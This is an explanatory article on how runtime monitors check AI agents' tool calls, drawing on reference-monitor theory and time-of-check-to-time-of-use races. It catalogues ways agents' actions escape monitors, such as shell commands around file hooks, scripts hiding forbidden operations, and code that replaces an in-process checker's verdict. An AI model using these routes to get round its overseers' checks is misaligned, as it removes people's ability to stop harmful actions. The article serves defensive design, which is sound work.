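# Complete mediation and race conditions in the real-time monitoring of AI agents' actions

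## What it means to check an agent's action before it happens

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to software tools. The model reads a task, requests an action such as running a command or sending a payment, receives the result, and selects the next action. A runtime monitor checks those actions while the agent works, using fixed rules, a trained classifier or a second language model. The monitor can prevent harm only if it reaches a verdict before the action takes effect. After that, someone has to repair the damage, if it can be repaired. Prevention also requires that every action pass through the check and that the facts behind the verdict remain true until the action happens. Computer security researchers have studied these two conditions since the 1970s.

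### One turn of an agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the loop in the documentation for its agent software. The model receives a prompt and descriptions of the tools it may use, and replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is only a structured request, made up of a tool's name and arguments, and the model executes nothing itself. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and passes the result back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without any tool calls. An agent fixing failing tests might run them in its first turn, read two files in the next, then edit one file and run the tests again. Larger jobs can chain dozens of calls.

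Suppose a customer writes to an online shop's customer-service agent that a $400 coffee machine arrived broken. The shop's policy allows a refund if nobody has already compensated the customer. The agent looks up the order, finds that the shop has delivered the machine and sent no compensation, and proposes a tool call to refund $400. Meanwhile, other people can change the order. For example, a human colleague may be on the phone with the customer, arranging a replacement.

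The dispatching software sends the refund request to a payment processor. The commit point is somewhere on that path, and after it the caller cannot take the effect back on its own. An effect is any change that something outside the agent can observe, such as a written file or a sent request. For refunds the commit point comes early. According to *Cancel a refund*, a reference page from the payment company Stripe, software can cancel a refund only while its status is `requires_action`. Only refunds to payment methods that need something further from the customer get this status, and most card refunds never do. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* describes "a very short window" in which a person may be able to cancel a card refund by hand from the company's dashboard. By the time the result returns to the model, the agent's software usually cannot cancel a card refund.

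A monitor can run at several points on this path. One is between the model and the dispatching software, where it receives the tool's name and arguments. Anthropic's software lets developers attach a "hook" there, which is their own code that runs before the tool and can allow, change or block the call. The run continues after a blocked call. The model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach, which is one reason other routes to the same effect matter.

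The check can also sit beside the tool itself. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this for workflows with several agents, because a check on the first agent's input or the last agent's output misses the tool calls in between. *AgentBouncer* and *Kairos*, two research systems from late 2026, work at a lower level and monitor what the tool does while it runs. *AgentBouncer* intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or a network connection. *Kairos* puts the monitor at the host's input and output, inside an isolation layer that leaves the agent no other channel. The paper justifies this placement by arguing that a monitor at the dispatch stage sees only the actions an agent declares.

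### The reference monitor

The standard for judging these positions comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reports the work of a panel for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. The panel worried most about a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs. An agent that has read an attacker's text is in much the same position. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, assumes that an attacker can plant instructions in documents, messages or tool results, and requires the monitor to block a forbidden call even when the agent deliberately proposes it.

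Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference by any program to any program, data or device with a list of what that program may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
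2. It must always be invoked. If some group of programs skips the check, Anderson argued, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson showed how a real operating system, GCOS III, failed these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs called on the operating system's supervisor to read or write data, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off. The check was therefore not always invoked. Counting the supervisor as part of the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because the supervisor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had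 broken into it several times.

Anderson's rule also applies to agents. Suppose the shop has a script that resends failed refunds overnight without consulting the monitor. Under the rule, that script is part of the monitor, so somebody has to protect and verify it too.

The size requirement is hard to meet when the monitor is itself a language model, since nobody can test one exhaustively. But a builder can still use a small component to hold the action and enforce the monitor's verdict. *Agenra* goes further and checks calls with a compiled core whose functions have mathematical proofs written in the proof language Lean. Its checks still depend on much that must be trusted, including the compiler, the policy and the sources of fact. For example, if an attacker has altered the company directory, the monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still approve a message to the wrong address.

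Anderson's second requirement is now better known as complete mediation, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and they noted that it requires a foolproof way to identify who is making each request.

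A developer can easily leave a gap in the checks without noticing. In an example Anthropic gives from its own hooks, a developer wants to protect a file of secrets and attaches a check to the two tools that write and edit files. If the model writes the same file with a shell command, the check never runs. Ordinary use will not reveal the gap because, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted when they argued for small mechanisms, ordinary users seldom try improper routes.

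Saltzer and Schroeder attached a warning to the principle that is important for agents. Checking takes time, so designers are tempted to save the result of an earlier check and reuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted such proposals "examined skeptically", and insisted that the system update any saved results when someone's authority changes. *AgentBouncer*, a present-day example, sends any request that its prepared profile does not cover to a language model, then stores the decision and reuses it for the rest of the run. The model can also extend an approval from one resource to a parent, such as the folder that contains it, and the approval then covers everything below that parent. This surely saves many slow calls to the model, but an approval given in the first minute can cover a file created in the fortieth. How much this matters depends on what changes during a run, which cannot be determined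 from the cache alone.

### When the facts change after the check

Complete mediation guarantees that a check happens, but the result may no longer be right a moment later. A race condition is a fault in which the outcome depends on the uncontrolled order or timing of events, and the textbook example comes from Unix.

Some Unix programs run with the privileges of their owner instead of those of the person who starts them. Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, in a paper called *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, use the example of a printing program that runs as root, the all-powerful administrator account. It can read every file on the machine, but it should print only files that the user could have opened anyway. Unix gained a call for this purpose in 1979. With `access()`, the program asks whether the person who started it may read a given file, and if the answer is yes, it opens the file with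 `open()`. The attack goes like this:

1. The user creates a symbolic link, a name that points to another file. It points to a harmless document, and the user asks the program to print it.
2. The program calls `access()`, which follows the link, finds the harmless document and approves.
3. The user points the link at the system's protected password file.
4. The program calls `open()` on the same name. It now opens the password file, using root's privileges, and prints it.

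Both calls worked as specified. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that both take a file's name, which may refer to a different file by the time of the second call. Security researchers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) race.

An operation is atomic if it either happens with no other event coming between its parts or does not happen at all. Each Unix call is atomic, but a sequence of calls is not. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) proved that rechecking cannot make up for this. Whatever sequence of checks and other operations the program makes, the attacker can swap in the good file just before each check and the bad file just after it. Every check then examines the good file and every other operation uses the bad one, so the program has no inconsistency to detect. The proof assumes that the attacker can win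 each race and that the system offers no way to check and open a file in a single step.

Dean and Hu hoped to weaken the first assumption. The race was hard to win on the machines they tried, and on one single-processor computer their attack succeeded 14 times in a million attempts. They proposed repeating the check and the opening *k* more times, which forces the attacker to win 2*k* + 1 races. If the chance of winning one race is *p*, the chance of winning them all is about *p*<sup>2*k*+1</sup>, which they put below one in a million billion with seven extra rounds. A year later Borisov and colleagues beat that defence in at least 92 of 100 trials on each of three operating systems. They placed the files deep within directories that the computer had to fetch from disk, so that the program stalled in the middle of every call, and they watched the links' access times to see when each call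 began. An attacker could therefore lengthen the window for each race instead of relying on luck.

This suggests that a faster monitor won't solve the problem. MITRE likewise says that shortening the time between check and use makes an attack harder but doesn't fix the fault. An agent's attacker may even have an easier way to lengthen that time, such as supplying a long document that a language-model monitor must read before it can answer. Linux man-pages' *access(2)* instead suggests that the program temporarily take on the user's identity and then call `open()`, so that the operating system checks the permission as part of opening the file.

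In the shop example, the check-to-action window runs from the moment the monitor reads the facts it relies on to the moment the refund commits. Suppose the monitor reads the order at 10:00:00, finds no compensation and approves the refund. At 10:00:01 the colleague on the phone books a replacement, and at 10:00:03 the payment processor accepts the refund. The customer ends up with both a new coffee machine and $400, even though nobody attacked the system.

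Human approval can make the time between the check and the action much longer. OpenAI's guide describes a support agent whose tool for cancelling orders pauses until a person approves. The application may save the paused run and resume it later. If the approval arrives the next morning, it may be based on the order as it was the day before.

### When the check is late, silent or wrong

With a synchronous check, the action waits for the verdict. An asynchronous monitor reviews the action while the agent continues, so its verdict may come after the effect. Which one a developer gets can depend on a default setting. Anthropic's hooks make the agent wait unless the developer chooses otherwise, and a hook that runs asynchronously cannot block anything. In OpenAI's agent software, checks on the user's message run alongside the agent by default to save time, so tools may already have run when a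 check finds a problem. A held effect is a compromise between the two approaches. The agent continues, but the system keeps the effect from the outside world until the monitor releases or refuses it. *Kairos* adds the condition that the monitor must tell the agent about a refusal, because otherwise the agent will continue as if the effect had taken place.

A monitor may crash or run out of time before it reaches a verdict. A system that then lets the action through fails open, and one that refuses it fails closed. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred refusal as the default because people soon complain about a wrongful refusal but may not notice a wrongful permission. In Anthropic's software, a check that exceeds its time limit blocks the tool call, but a check that crashes lets the call go on to the normal permission rules unless the developer has set it to block. OpenAI tells developers of cybersecurity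 agents to fail closed when a review times out or becomes unavailable. The shop might reasonably fail closed for refunds and open for order lookups, since a stalled lookup annoys customers and wrongly allowing one does little harm.

A monitor that does answer can still be wrong. Its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it allows, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Because most actions are harmless, even a low false positive rate can mean that most of the actions it blocks are harmless. If 20 of 10,000 refund requests are improper, a monitor with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% stops 18 improper refunds and lets 2 through. It also blocks about 100 proper ones, so more than four in five of its refusals are mistakes. Neither rate covers the refund at 10:00:03, which the monitor judged correctly on facts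 that then changed, or the overnight script, which it never checked.

The builder of the shop's monitor first has to find the routes by which money can leave, and a point that all of them cross where the monitor can intercept it. The next step is to work out what can change between the check and the refund, and whether the agent notices by itself when something it read earlier is out of date or someone has to test for that. The builder then has to join the check and the refund so that nothing can happen between them. A person who presses pause, reject or cancel also needs to know that every action stops, including those already under way. After that, the builder can consider speed, which means deciding how much reasoning about policy fits into the time a customer will wait, which actions a slower language model can review while the agent carries on, and whether the shop can hold a refund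 until that model has answered. For each choice, the builder also has to ask how good the evidence is, since much of it comes from measurements made in 2025 and 2026.

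## Choosing where to intercept so that no action escapes

A builder can look for paths around the check in this order:

1. List every effect the agent can cause.
2. For each effect, list every path that leads to it, including paths nobody means the agent to use.
3. Choose an interception point that all of those paths cross. If there is none, close the paths that avoid it or add a second point.
4. Try to cause each effect without the monitor recording it.

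The procedure starts with effects because a list of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) inventoried one coding agent's tools from the inside. Only 30% were visible at the start of a session, and the agent could load others later. Takashita also sorted the agent's possible effects into ten kinds and asked what would happen if a deny-list removed every named tool for an effect. Five of the ten would still be reachable through the shell, the program that runs typed commands.

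In the shop example, one effect is that money leaves the company. The refund tool can cause this, and so might a shell command, a script, a second agent or the overnight job that resends failed refunds. For the second step, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) gives a useful checklist of 15 paths by which agent software reaches the outside world. Several are easy to overlook. For instance, a background process can keep running after its tool call has returned, and the agent can leave a job with the system's scheduler or ask a helper program on the same machine to relay a request. A tool server can also send requests back to the agent's software.

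### What a monitor can see from each point

Suppose the shop gives its agent a shell for working with spreadsheets. The agent writes a script called `settle.py`, which reads a file of complaints, takes the payment processor's key from a configuration file and requests refunds for 40 customers. Then the agent runs it.

A hook at the point where the agent's software dispatches tools receives two calls, one to write the file and one to run `python settle.py`. It has the tool names, arguments and session context, but no record of the 40 refunds. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) acknowledges this limit in its introduction to Prempti, a tool that checks coding agents' calls against rules. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives both commands but cannot observe what the program then does.

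A monitor could try to read the script when the agent writes it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well checks on tool calls cope with indirect actions. An agent broke each of 38 rules from real coding projects, such as running the tests before committing a change, in three ways: with a direct tool call, with a script written earlier, and by hiding the forbidden operation in a secondary file behind a harmless-looking command. Three kinds of tool-level check (a language model, pattern matching and information-flow tracking) did about as well as the paper's kernel monitor on the direct violations but detected almost none of the hidden ones. Overall, they detected between 34% and 40% of violations, compared with 77% for the kernel monitor.

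Even a single command can change after the hook has read it, because the software that launches it may parse the text differently. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) describes a safe way to test for this by keeping the normal launch but replacing the final program with one that only reports the text it received.

The hook also has to run where the agent can't bypass or tamper with it. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, lists three ways around a safety library that runs inside the agent's process: the agent's code can skip the library, replace its checking function with one that approves everything, or alter the verdict before anything acts on it. *AgentKernel* (2026) makes the same objection to governance toolkits that developers import into the agent's process.

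A gateway for tool servers sits between the agent and the programs that offer it tools over a network, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It can read the full content of every call it relays. But `settle.py` contacts the payment processor directly, so its request doesn't pass through the gateway. In the analysis by Toyoda and colleagues, a plain gateway checks only one of the 15 paths, and one that also relays calls to local tool servers checks three. *Mandato* (2026) makes a gateway harder to bypass by having the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway's cryptographic identity. This protects those servers but not services the agent can reach some other way.

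The operating system's kernel handles the files a program opens and the connections it makes. A monitor in the kernel can detect Python starting, opening the complaints and the configuration file, and connecting to the payment processor. But its records don't include the content of the files or connections, so it can't distinguish a $400 refund from a request for the account balance. The records also don't show which customer's complaint led to the connection.

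Builders can expect to lose a good deal of meaning at this level. Zheng and colleagues studied 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 software projects. About 17% concerned only matters such as reasoning or style, another 38% required inspecting file contents, and kernel events could decide the remaining 45%. Even some of those can be evaded. For example, a rule against running `git` misses a custom program that does the same job, although the kernel can still observe that program's connections.

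Refusals also become less useful when they don't tell the agent which rule it broke. The agent went on to comply in 97.7% of detected violations when ActPlane explained the broken rule, compared with 31.4% when it received a generic denial. *AgentSight* (2025) tries to recover the missing context by matching kernel records with intercepted traffic between the agent and its model.

ActPlane can refuse an operation before it happens or kill the offending process afterwards. Killing `settle.py` after its first request might prevent the other 39 refunds, but not the first.

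A monitor at the network exit can examine whatever leaves the machine. If it can decrypt the traffic, it can read all 40 refund requests and their amounts. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a commercial system that decrypts agents' traffic on a separate processor that software on the host cannot alter. A monitor at the exit cannot see changes that stay on the machine, such as a script deleting the complaints file, and a request alone doesn't show why the agent made it. A simpler use of the exit is to block every destination except the gateway. When Toyoda and colleagues did this, a separate kernel record confirmed that the block stopped both direct network actions they tried.

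*Kairos* runs the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer of its own, and places a monitor at the boundary to handle whatever crosses to the outside. This simplifies monitoring because a file that `settle.py` changes inside the machine does not yet count as an effect if nothing outside can read it. The 40 requests do have to cross the boundary, but they reach the monitor as network traffic, which it must interpret. Sentry gets some context by reading the memory of the agent's container or virtual machine from outside. The builder also has to identify every crossing point, including any folders shared with the host as well as network connections.

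The remaining place to intercept is the service that holds the credential. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), secrets exist only on the gateway. The agent refers to them by name, and the gateway fills in the real value after authorising the call. `settle.py` would then find no key in the configuration file. It would have to ask the service for each refund, and the service could check the order and the amount. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) also keeps the credential behind the boundary, and judges each call by its operation and resource instead of the tool's name. Neither design helps with actions that need no secret, such as deleting a local file or posting customers' addresses on an open website.

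For refunds, the credential service is probably the best place to intercept. The payment processor rejects any request without the key, so every refund has to go through the service that holds it, including refunds from the overnight script once the shop has deleted the script's own copy. A closed network exit would stop most leaks of customer data, and a dispatch hook would supply context that the other two lack.

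### Counting the paths and testing them

Son's *Governed MCP* is a rare case of a developer counting the paths and publishing an unflattering result. It places a checking gateway in the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system where agents run inside a sandbox. The first version of the paper claimed that the gateway mediated 100% of 123 paths. Son has withdrawn that claim. A rebuilt test found 59 paths, of which the gateway mediated 43:

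| Kind of path | Total | Checked | Read-only, no check | No protected resource | Reaches a resource unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions open to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Registered MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

According to Son, ten of the 16 unchecked paths need no verdict because they only return descriptive information or touch nothing protected. The other six, `put`, `fetch`, `kv_set`, `kv_get`, `send_msg` and `recv_msg`, are a gap. Judging by their names, they seem to store data, fetch it and exchange messages, which a monitor should check. The gateway covers 43 of the 49 paths that need a verdict, or 88%. The sandbox gives agents no direct access to system calls, so the gap concerns programs that run outside it.

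The count also depends on the list being complete. For the 20 tools, the test requested a verdict from the gateway without running anything. This confirms that the gateway can return a verdict for each tool, but it can't reveal a path that Son didn't list. Son also excludes kernel flaws and cases where an argument refers to something different after the check, and assumes that the compiler isolates the sandbox correctly.

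A stronger test compares the monitor's log with a record that the monitor does not control. Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions through agent software, with no language model involved, while a separate sensor recorded events in the kernel. Any action in the sensor's record without a matching decision in the monitor's log had bypassed the monitor. They started each run only after the monitor had refused a forbidden test action and logged the refusal. Otherwise, actions missed because the monitor was still starting would look like gaps in its coverage.

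In principle, a monitor in the kernel covers 13 of the 15 paths unconditionally, but in testing ActPlane checked only seven of the 15 actions. It missed all seven tool calls, for which it had no suitable hook, and one network message of a type that its documentation lists as a gap. A setup that combined a permission check in the agent's software with a gateway also checked only seven actions. It checked every tool call, but eight actions that wrote files, started processes, opened connections or read credentials went ahead unchecked.

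These measurements covered only four of the 15 paths, and the verdicts on the other 11 come from analysis of the designs. One classification is also debatable. *guardscope* gives Claude Code's tools for reading, writing and editing files as examples of operations with no dispatch for a hook to inspect, yet Anthropic's hooks can check calls to those tools. A builder should therefore test the 15 paths on the actual product rather than rely on the published verdicts.

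The shop can run the same kind of test without a kernel sensor. It can open a test account with the payment processor, attempt a refund by every path on its list, and compare the processor's record of refunds with the monitor's log. A refund that appears only in the processor's record took a path the monitor does not cover.

Many monitors can also run without blocking anything. Prempti's monitor mode evaluates every call and logs the result but lets the call proceed, while its default guardrails mode enforces the verdicts. CNCF recommends starting in monitor mode for a few sessions to learn what the agent touches and adjust the rules. This is sensible, but a few sessions will reveal only the paths the agent happened to take. A full log also doesn't show that the monitor can stop anything, so the test needs at least one action that the monitor must refuse.

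### Searching the code for paths around the check

Tests cover only the paths that someone thought to try, while a static check, which examines a program's code without running it, can in principle follow every path. The best-documented attempt at such a check was on the Linux kernel. Developers of the Linux Security Modules framework had added hooks to the kernel that let a security module refuse an operation, and by version 2.4.16 there were 216 hooks.

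Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards (2002), in *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, explain why the hooks were so scattered. Every request from a program enters the kernel through the system-call interface, so a single layer of checks there would be easy to verify, but it would be open to time-of-check-to-time-of-use races. Placing each hook beside the operation it protects reduces that risk but leaves no single place to inspect.

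Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, automated the inspection. They labelled each sensitive object, such as a file or a network socket, "unchecked" where it first appeared in a function. Passing a hook changed the label to "checked", and functions that read or altered the object required that label. The analysis tool CQUAL then searched for any path by which an unchecked object could reach such a function.

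It reported 524 errors across four parts of the kernel. Most were false alarms, but the team showed that at least one was exploitable. In the code for locking files, the kernel looked up a file from its number and checked it, then passed the number instead of the file to a later function, which looked the number up again. Between the check and the second lookup, another thread of the user's program could make the number refer to a different file, and the kernel would lock a file that the hook had never examined. Ordinary test programs don't switch files at that moment, so running them would probably not have exposed the fault.

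*Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) describes a companion tool built by the same researchers. The tool recorded the checks made while the kernel ran and looked for operations that sometimes lacked a check they usually had. According to Jaeger and colleagues, it found five significant anomalies, four of which proved to be bugs. However, it could examine only the code that the test programs reached.

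Static analysis also had blind spots. Zhang and colleagues ignored global variables, which made up less than 2% of the sensitive objects, and their tool could wrongly treat an object taken from inside a larger data structure as already checked. They also had to decide in advance which types of object were sensitive, and the tool would not report a missing check on any type they left out.

Agent software is harder to analyse in some ways. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) includes a static checker that finds direct calls to functions that developers have registered as having effects. It does not cover calls whose target the program chooses at run time, or calls inside third-party libraries. A scan of the shop's code could not have found `settle.py` either, because the agent had not written it yet.

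Following calls through the code still works much better than searching for forbidden words. Takashita built a trading application and planted eight holes in it. A reachability check caught all eight, while the existing deny-list of strings caught two. Eight planted holes in the author's own program can't establish a general success rate, but one of Prempti's published rules shows how a string list can fail. The rule blocks commands that feed downloaded text straight into a shell. It looks for strings such as `| bash` and `|bash`, but a command with two spaces after the bar contains neither.

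### Auditing the list of exemptions

Most monitors deliberately skip actions that their builders consider safe. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, for example, exempt some actions from review. Mediation is then complete only for the actions that aren't exempt, and each exemption assumes that an action is safe, which may be wrong or may stop being true.

The kernel researchers also depended on such a list. Many of their false alarms came from functions that only initialised an object or counted how many programs were using it. Zhang and colleagues identified these "safe" functions by hand and exempted them, which cut the number of errors by about 75%. They expected the list to stay fairly stable between kernel versions, but somebody still had to check that the functions had not changed. Jaeger and colleagues therefore proposed an automatic warning whenever an exempt function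 gained a new sensitive operation.

The builder should also audit an agent's exemptions. For each entry, the builder should write down why the action is safe, then try to use it to cause an effect. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns of "read-only" commands that run other programs. For example, the Unix command `find` searches for files but has an option that runs any command on each file it finds. The same paper warns that an "allow" from a hook may override a rule that forbids the action, so the audit should cover both the rules and the order in which they apply. The builder should repeat the audit whenever a tool, its settings or its version changes.

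Even an action that is harmless on its own may need a record. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives verdicts only on events designated as actions, such as sending an email, but it also tracks messages and tool results. An email may be fine if it draws on a public document but a leak if it draws on a confidential file. The shop can safely let order lookups through without a verdict, but if it doesn't log them, the monitor will have no record of whose details the agent read before it wrote to an outside address. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues for observing actions that the monitor isn't meant to block, because later decisions depend on that history.

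### Child agents and new tools

An agent can hand part of its task to a child agent, which makes its own tool calls. According to Toyoda and colleagues, a dispatch hook covers those calls only if the child uses the same dispatching software or inherits its checks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sends all agents' calls through one gateway and lets permissions narrow but not widen at each handover. ActPlane applies a process's rules to everything that process starts, and a child can add to these rules but not remove any. The rules do not reach a child on another machine or a job that the system's scheduler starts later, because neither descends from the original process.

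Approving each child agent separately may not keep the number of agents under control. Takashita models the problem as a branching process. If each agent asks to start *b* children and the approver accepts each request with probability *p*, each agent starts *bp* children on average. The population dies out if *bp* is below 1 and can grow without limit if *bp* is above 1, so the threshold is an approval rate of 1/*b*. With four requests per agent, the threshold is 25%, so approving 30% of requests is too many. Takashita concludes that above the threshold only a fixed limit on the total number of agents contains the growth. The calculation assumes that every agent behaves alike, but it gives builders a good reason to set a limit in advance.

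New tools create new paths even when the number of agents stays the same. Suppose the shop connects a tool that issues store vouchers. The agent can now compensate a customer without using the payment processor, and a monitor that guards only the processor's key will never receive the request. To guard against this, a builder can make the gateway refuse any tool that nobody has matched to its effects, and repeat the four steps before allowing it.

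## Finding what can change between the check and the action

Even when every refund passes through a monitor, the monitor can approve a refund based on facts that change before the money moves. Research on this problem in AI agents has barely begun. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, lists only two papers in its category for time-of-check-to-time-of-use races. But much of what operating-system researchers learned about finding the same fault applies to an agent's monitor.

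### Two conditions for an exploitable race

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes two conditions that must both hold before anyone can exploit such a flaw. The programming condition holds when a program learns something in one step and relies on it in a later one, leaving an interval between them. The environmental condition holds when someone the program should not trust can make what it learned false during that interval. With `access()` and `open()`, the two calls create the interval, and the attacker's control of the link makes it exploitable. The same code would be safe if the file were in a directory that the attacker couldn't alter.

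A builder can find the intervals by reading the monitor's design, but who can change a fact depends on where the system runs and who has access to it. Bishop and Dilger's search tool therefore looked only for intervals and left a human analyst to assess the environment. When they ran it on the mail program sendmail, it reported 24 possible intervals. They checked these by hand and kept five, all of which allowed unauthorised actions in a suitable environment. One of the five let a user make other people's confidential files readable.

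Their analysis depends on the difference between two ways of referring to a file. The operating system looks up a path name, such as `/tmp/report`, each time a program uses it. A file descriptor is a number that the system assigns when the program opens a file, and it refers directly to that file. Another process may be able to change which file the path name leads to, but it can't make the program's descriptor refer to a different file. Two calls that use the same path name can therefore reach different files. Wei and Pu, in *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, counted 224 pairs of file-system calls that may allow this kind of attack.

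Bishop and Dilger proved that changing any directory along a path can change which file the name reaches, so the analyst has to check who can alter each one. Even if the program uses a descriptor, someone may be able to rewrite the file's contents while the descriptor still refers to it. This matters much more if the program is about to read the file than if it is about to overwrite it.

No tool can do this review completely, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it contains an exploitable flaw of this type. Bishop and Dilger showed this using Rice's theorem, a general result about the limits of analysing programs.

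An agent's monitor usually meets the programming condition by design, because it reads some facts and other software acts on its decision later. The builder therefore works mostly on the environmental condition, which is whether anything can change those facts in between.

### Security wrappers outside the kernel's locks

The closest precedent for an agent's monitor is the system-call wrapper. It intercepts a program's request to the operating system, examines it, and either refuses it or passes it to the kernel. Research sandboxes and commercial antivirus software used wrappers to add a security policy without rewriting the kernel.

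In 2003 Garfinkel, in *Traps and Pitfalls*, described the mistakes that came to light over several versions of one such sandbox, Janus. When a program under Janus tried to open a file, a small kernel module put the program to sleep and notified a separate policy process. That process read the details of the request and returned a verdict, and if the verdict was favourable, the kernel went on to open the file. The program waited for the verdict, but the rest of the machine kept running. Other processes, and other threads of the same program, could change what the request meant before the kernel carried it out. Garfinkel describes five races of this kind:

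| What changes after Janus approves | Effect on the approved request |
|---|---|
| A symbolic link in the path | The path leads to a different file |
| The location of the program's current directory | A path that starts from that directory leads somewhere else |
| The memory that holds the arguments | The kernel reads a different path from the one Janus read |
| A current directory that two threads share | The same short file name refers to a file in another directory |
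| A set of descriptors that two threads share | The same number refers to a different file or connection |

The wording of the request changes only in the third case. In the other four, Janus could have kept a perfect copy of the request and still predicted its effect incorrectly. Races between threads were so hard to prevent that Janus did not support multi-threaded programs.

Forbidding the dangerous changes was also difficult. Garfinkel examines three policies meant to stop symbolic-link races. Janus could refuse to let a program create links to protected files, but some links already exist. It could forbid creating or renaming links altogether, but the program can still rename a directory that contains one. It could refuse to open a path that ends in a link, but an earlier part of the path may also be a link.

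Janus also made errors because it kept its own records of the system's state. It recorded each network socket's protocol when a program created the socket, and checked that record when the program later asked to use the socket. The developers had overlooked a Unix call that makes an existing descriptor number refer to another socket. After such a call, Janus could approve a UDP connection under the policy's rules for TCP, which were different. Programmers with long Unix experience had written the code, and several other people had read it, but nobody noticed the fault until a rewrite several years later. Garfinkel advises querying the operating system directly whenever possible.

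In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson attacked three wrapper systems and found exploitable races in all of them. The Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit (GSWTK) came with ready-made wrappers, Systrace shipped with OpenBSD and NetBSD, and CerbNG was an add-on for FreeBSD. Watson tested and bypassed two Systrace policies: a prerelease mode of Sudo that logged the commands people ran with another user's privileges, and Sysjail, which confined programs to part of a machine. After attacking some of the GSWTK wrappers and inspecting the rest, Watson found at least one flaw in 16 of the 23 that ran on Unix.

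Most cases arose because the wrapper and the kernel read the same argument separately. The kernel copies a simple argument, such as a number, only once, and the wrapper examines that copy. But a file path or network address stays in the program's own memory, and the request contains only a pointer to it. The wrapper follows the pointer and copies the value to check it, and the kernel later follows the same pointer and makes a second copy to use. If another thread changes the memory between the two reads, the kernel uses a value the wrapper didn't approve. Sysjail, for instance, could approve one network address while the kernel assigned the program a different one. Some GSWTK wrappers avoided the problem because they relied only on the number that identifies a system call or on the kernel's own record of a program's privileges, neither of which a program can rewrite in its memory.

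Changing an argument after the check can let a forbidden request through, and it can also undo a monitor's edits or make its log wrong. Some wrappers replaced an argument with a safer value, but the program could change it again before the kernel read it. Others only kept a log, which could then record something that never happened. With Sudo, an attacker could use this to keep later activity out of the audit trail. An agent's log could be wrong in the same way if the monitor writes it from its own copy of each request, because what ran may differ from that copy.

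Watson calls a race "syntactic" if the values change and "semantic" if the wrapper and the kernel interpret the same values differently, such as when a link's target changes. Having the wrapper and the kernel use a single copy of the arguments would eliminate only the syntactic races. Likewise, if a builder freezes the text of a tool call, what the text refers to can still change.

As Watson points out, the wrappers appeared to meet Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor because they ran in the kernel's protected memory, examined system calls on their way in, and avoided complex changes to the kernel. In his summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson writes that the old assumption that a system call is atomic misled their designers. Dean and Hu had relied on the same assumption in their proof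 about `access()`, but that assumption fails once a wrapper and the kernel handle the same call separately. OSnews reported that Sysjail's developers withdrew it and advised against any use, and that NetBSD disabled Systrace by default in its next release.

### Five things that can change while the monitor decides

An agent's monitor is in much the same position as Janus, because it can make the agent wait but usually can't stop the payment processor, the web page or the rest of the staff. Garfinkel tells implementers to consider all the state a request relies on, which parts of the system can modify it, and what can happen between the decision and the end of the call. For an agent, that state falls into five groups: the arguments, the objects that names point to, the state of the world, the authority behind an approval, and the monitor's own counters.

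The arguments can change if the software reads or builds them more than once. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53822* (2026) describes such a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that can run commands on its user's machine. Corgea's *OpenClaw* explains that when a command ran through a shell wrapper, the program could approve one list of arguments and then build another for execution. This closely resembles Watson's double read. To find such flaws, a builder can trace the request from the monitor to the tool and look for any step that reconstructs it, such as a retry or a template that the software fills in after approval.

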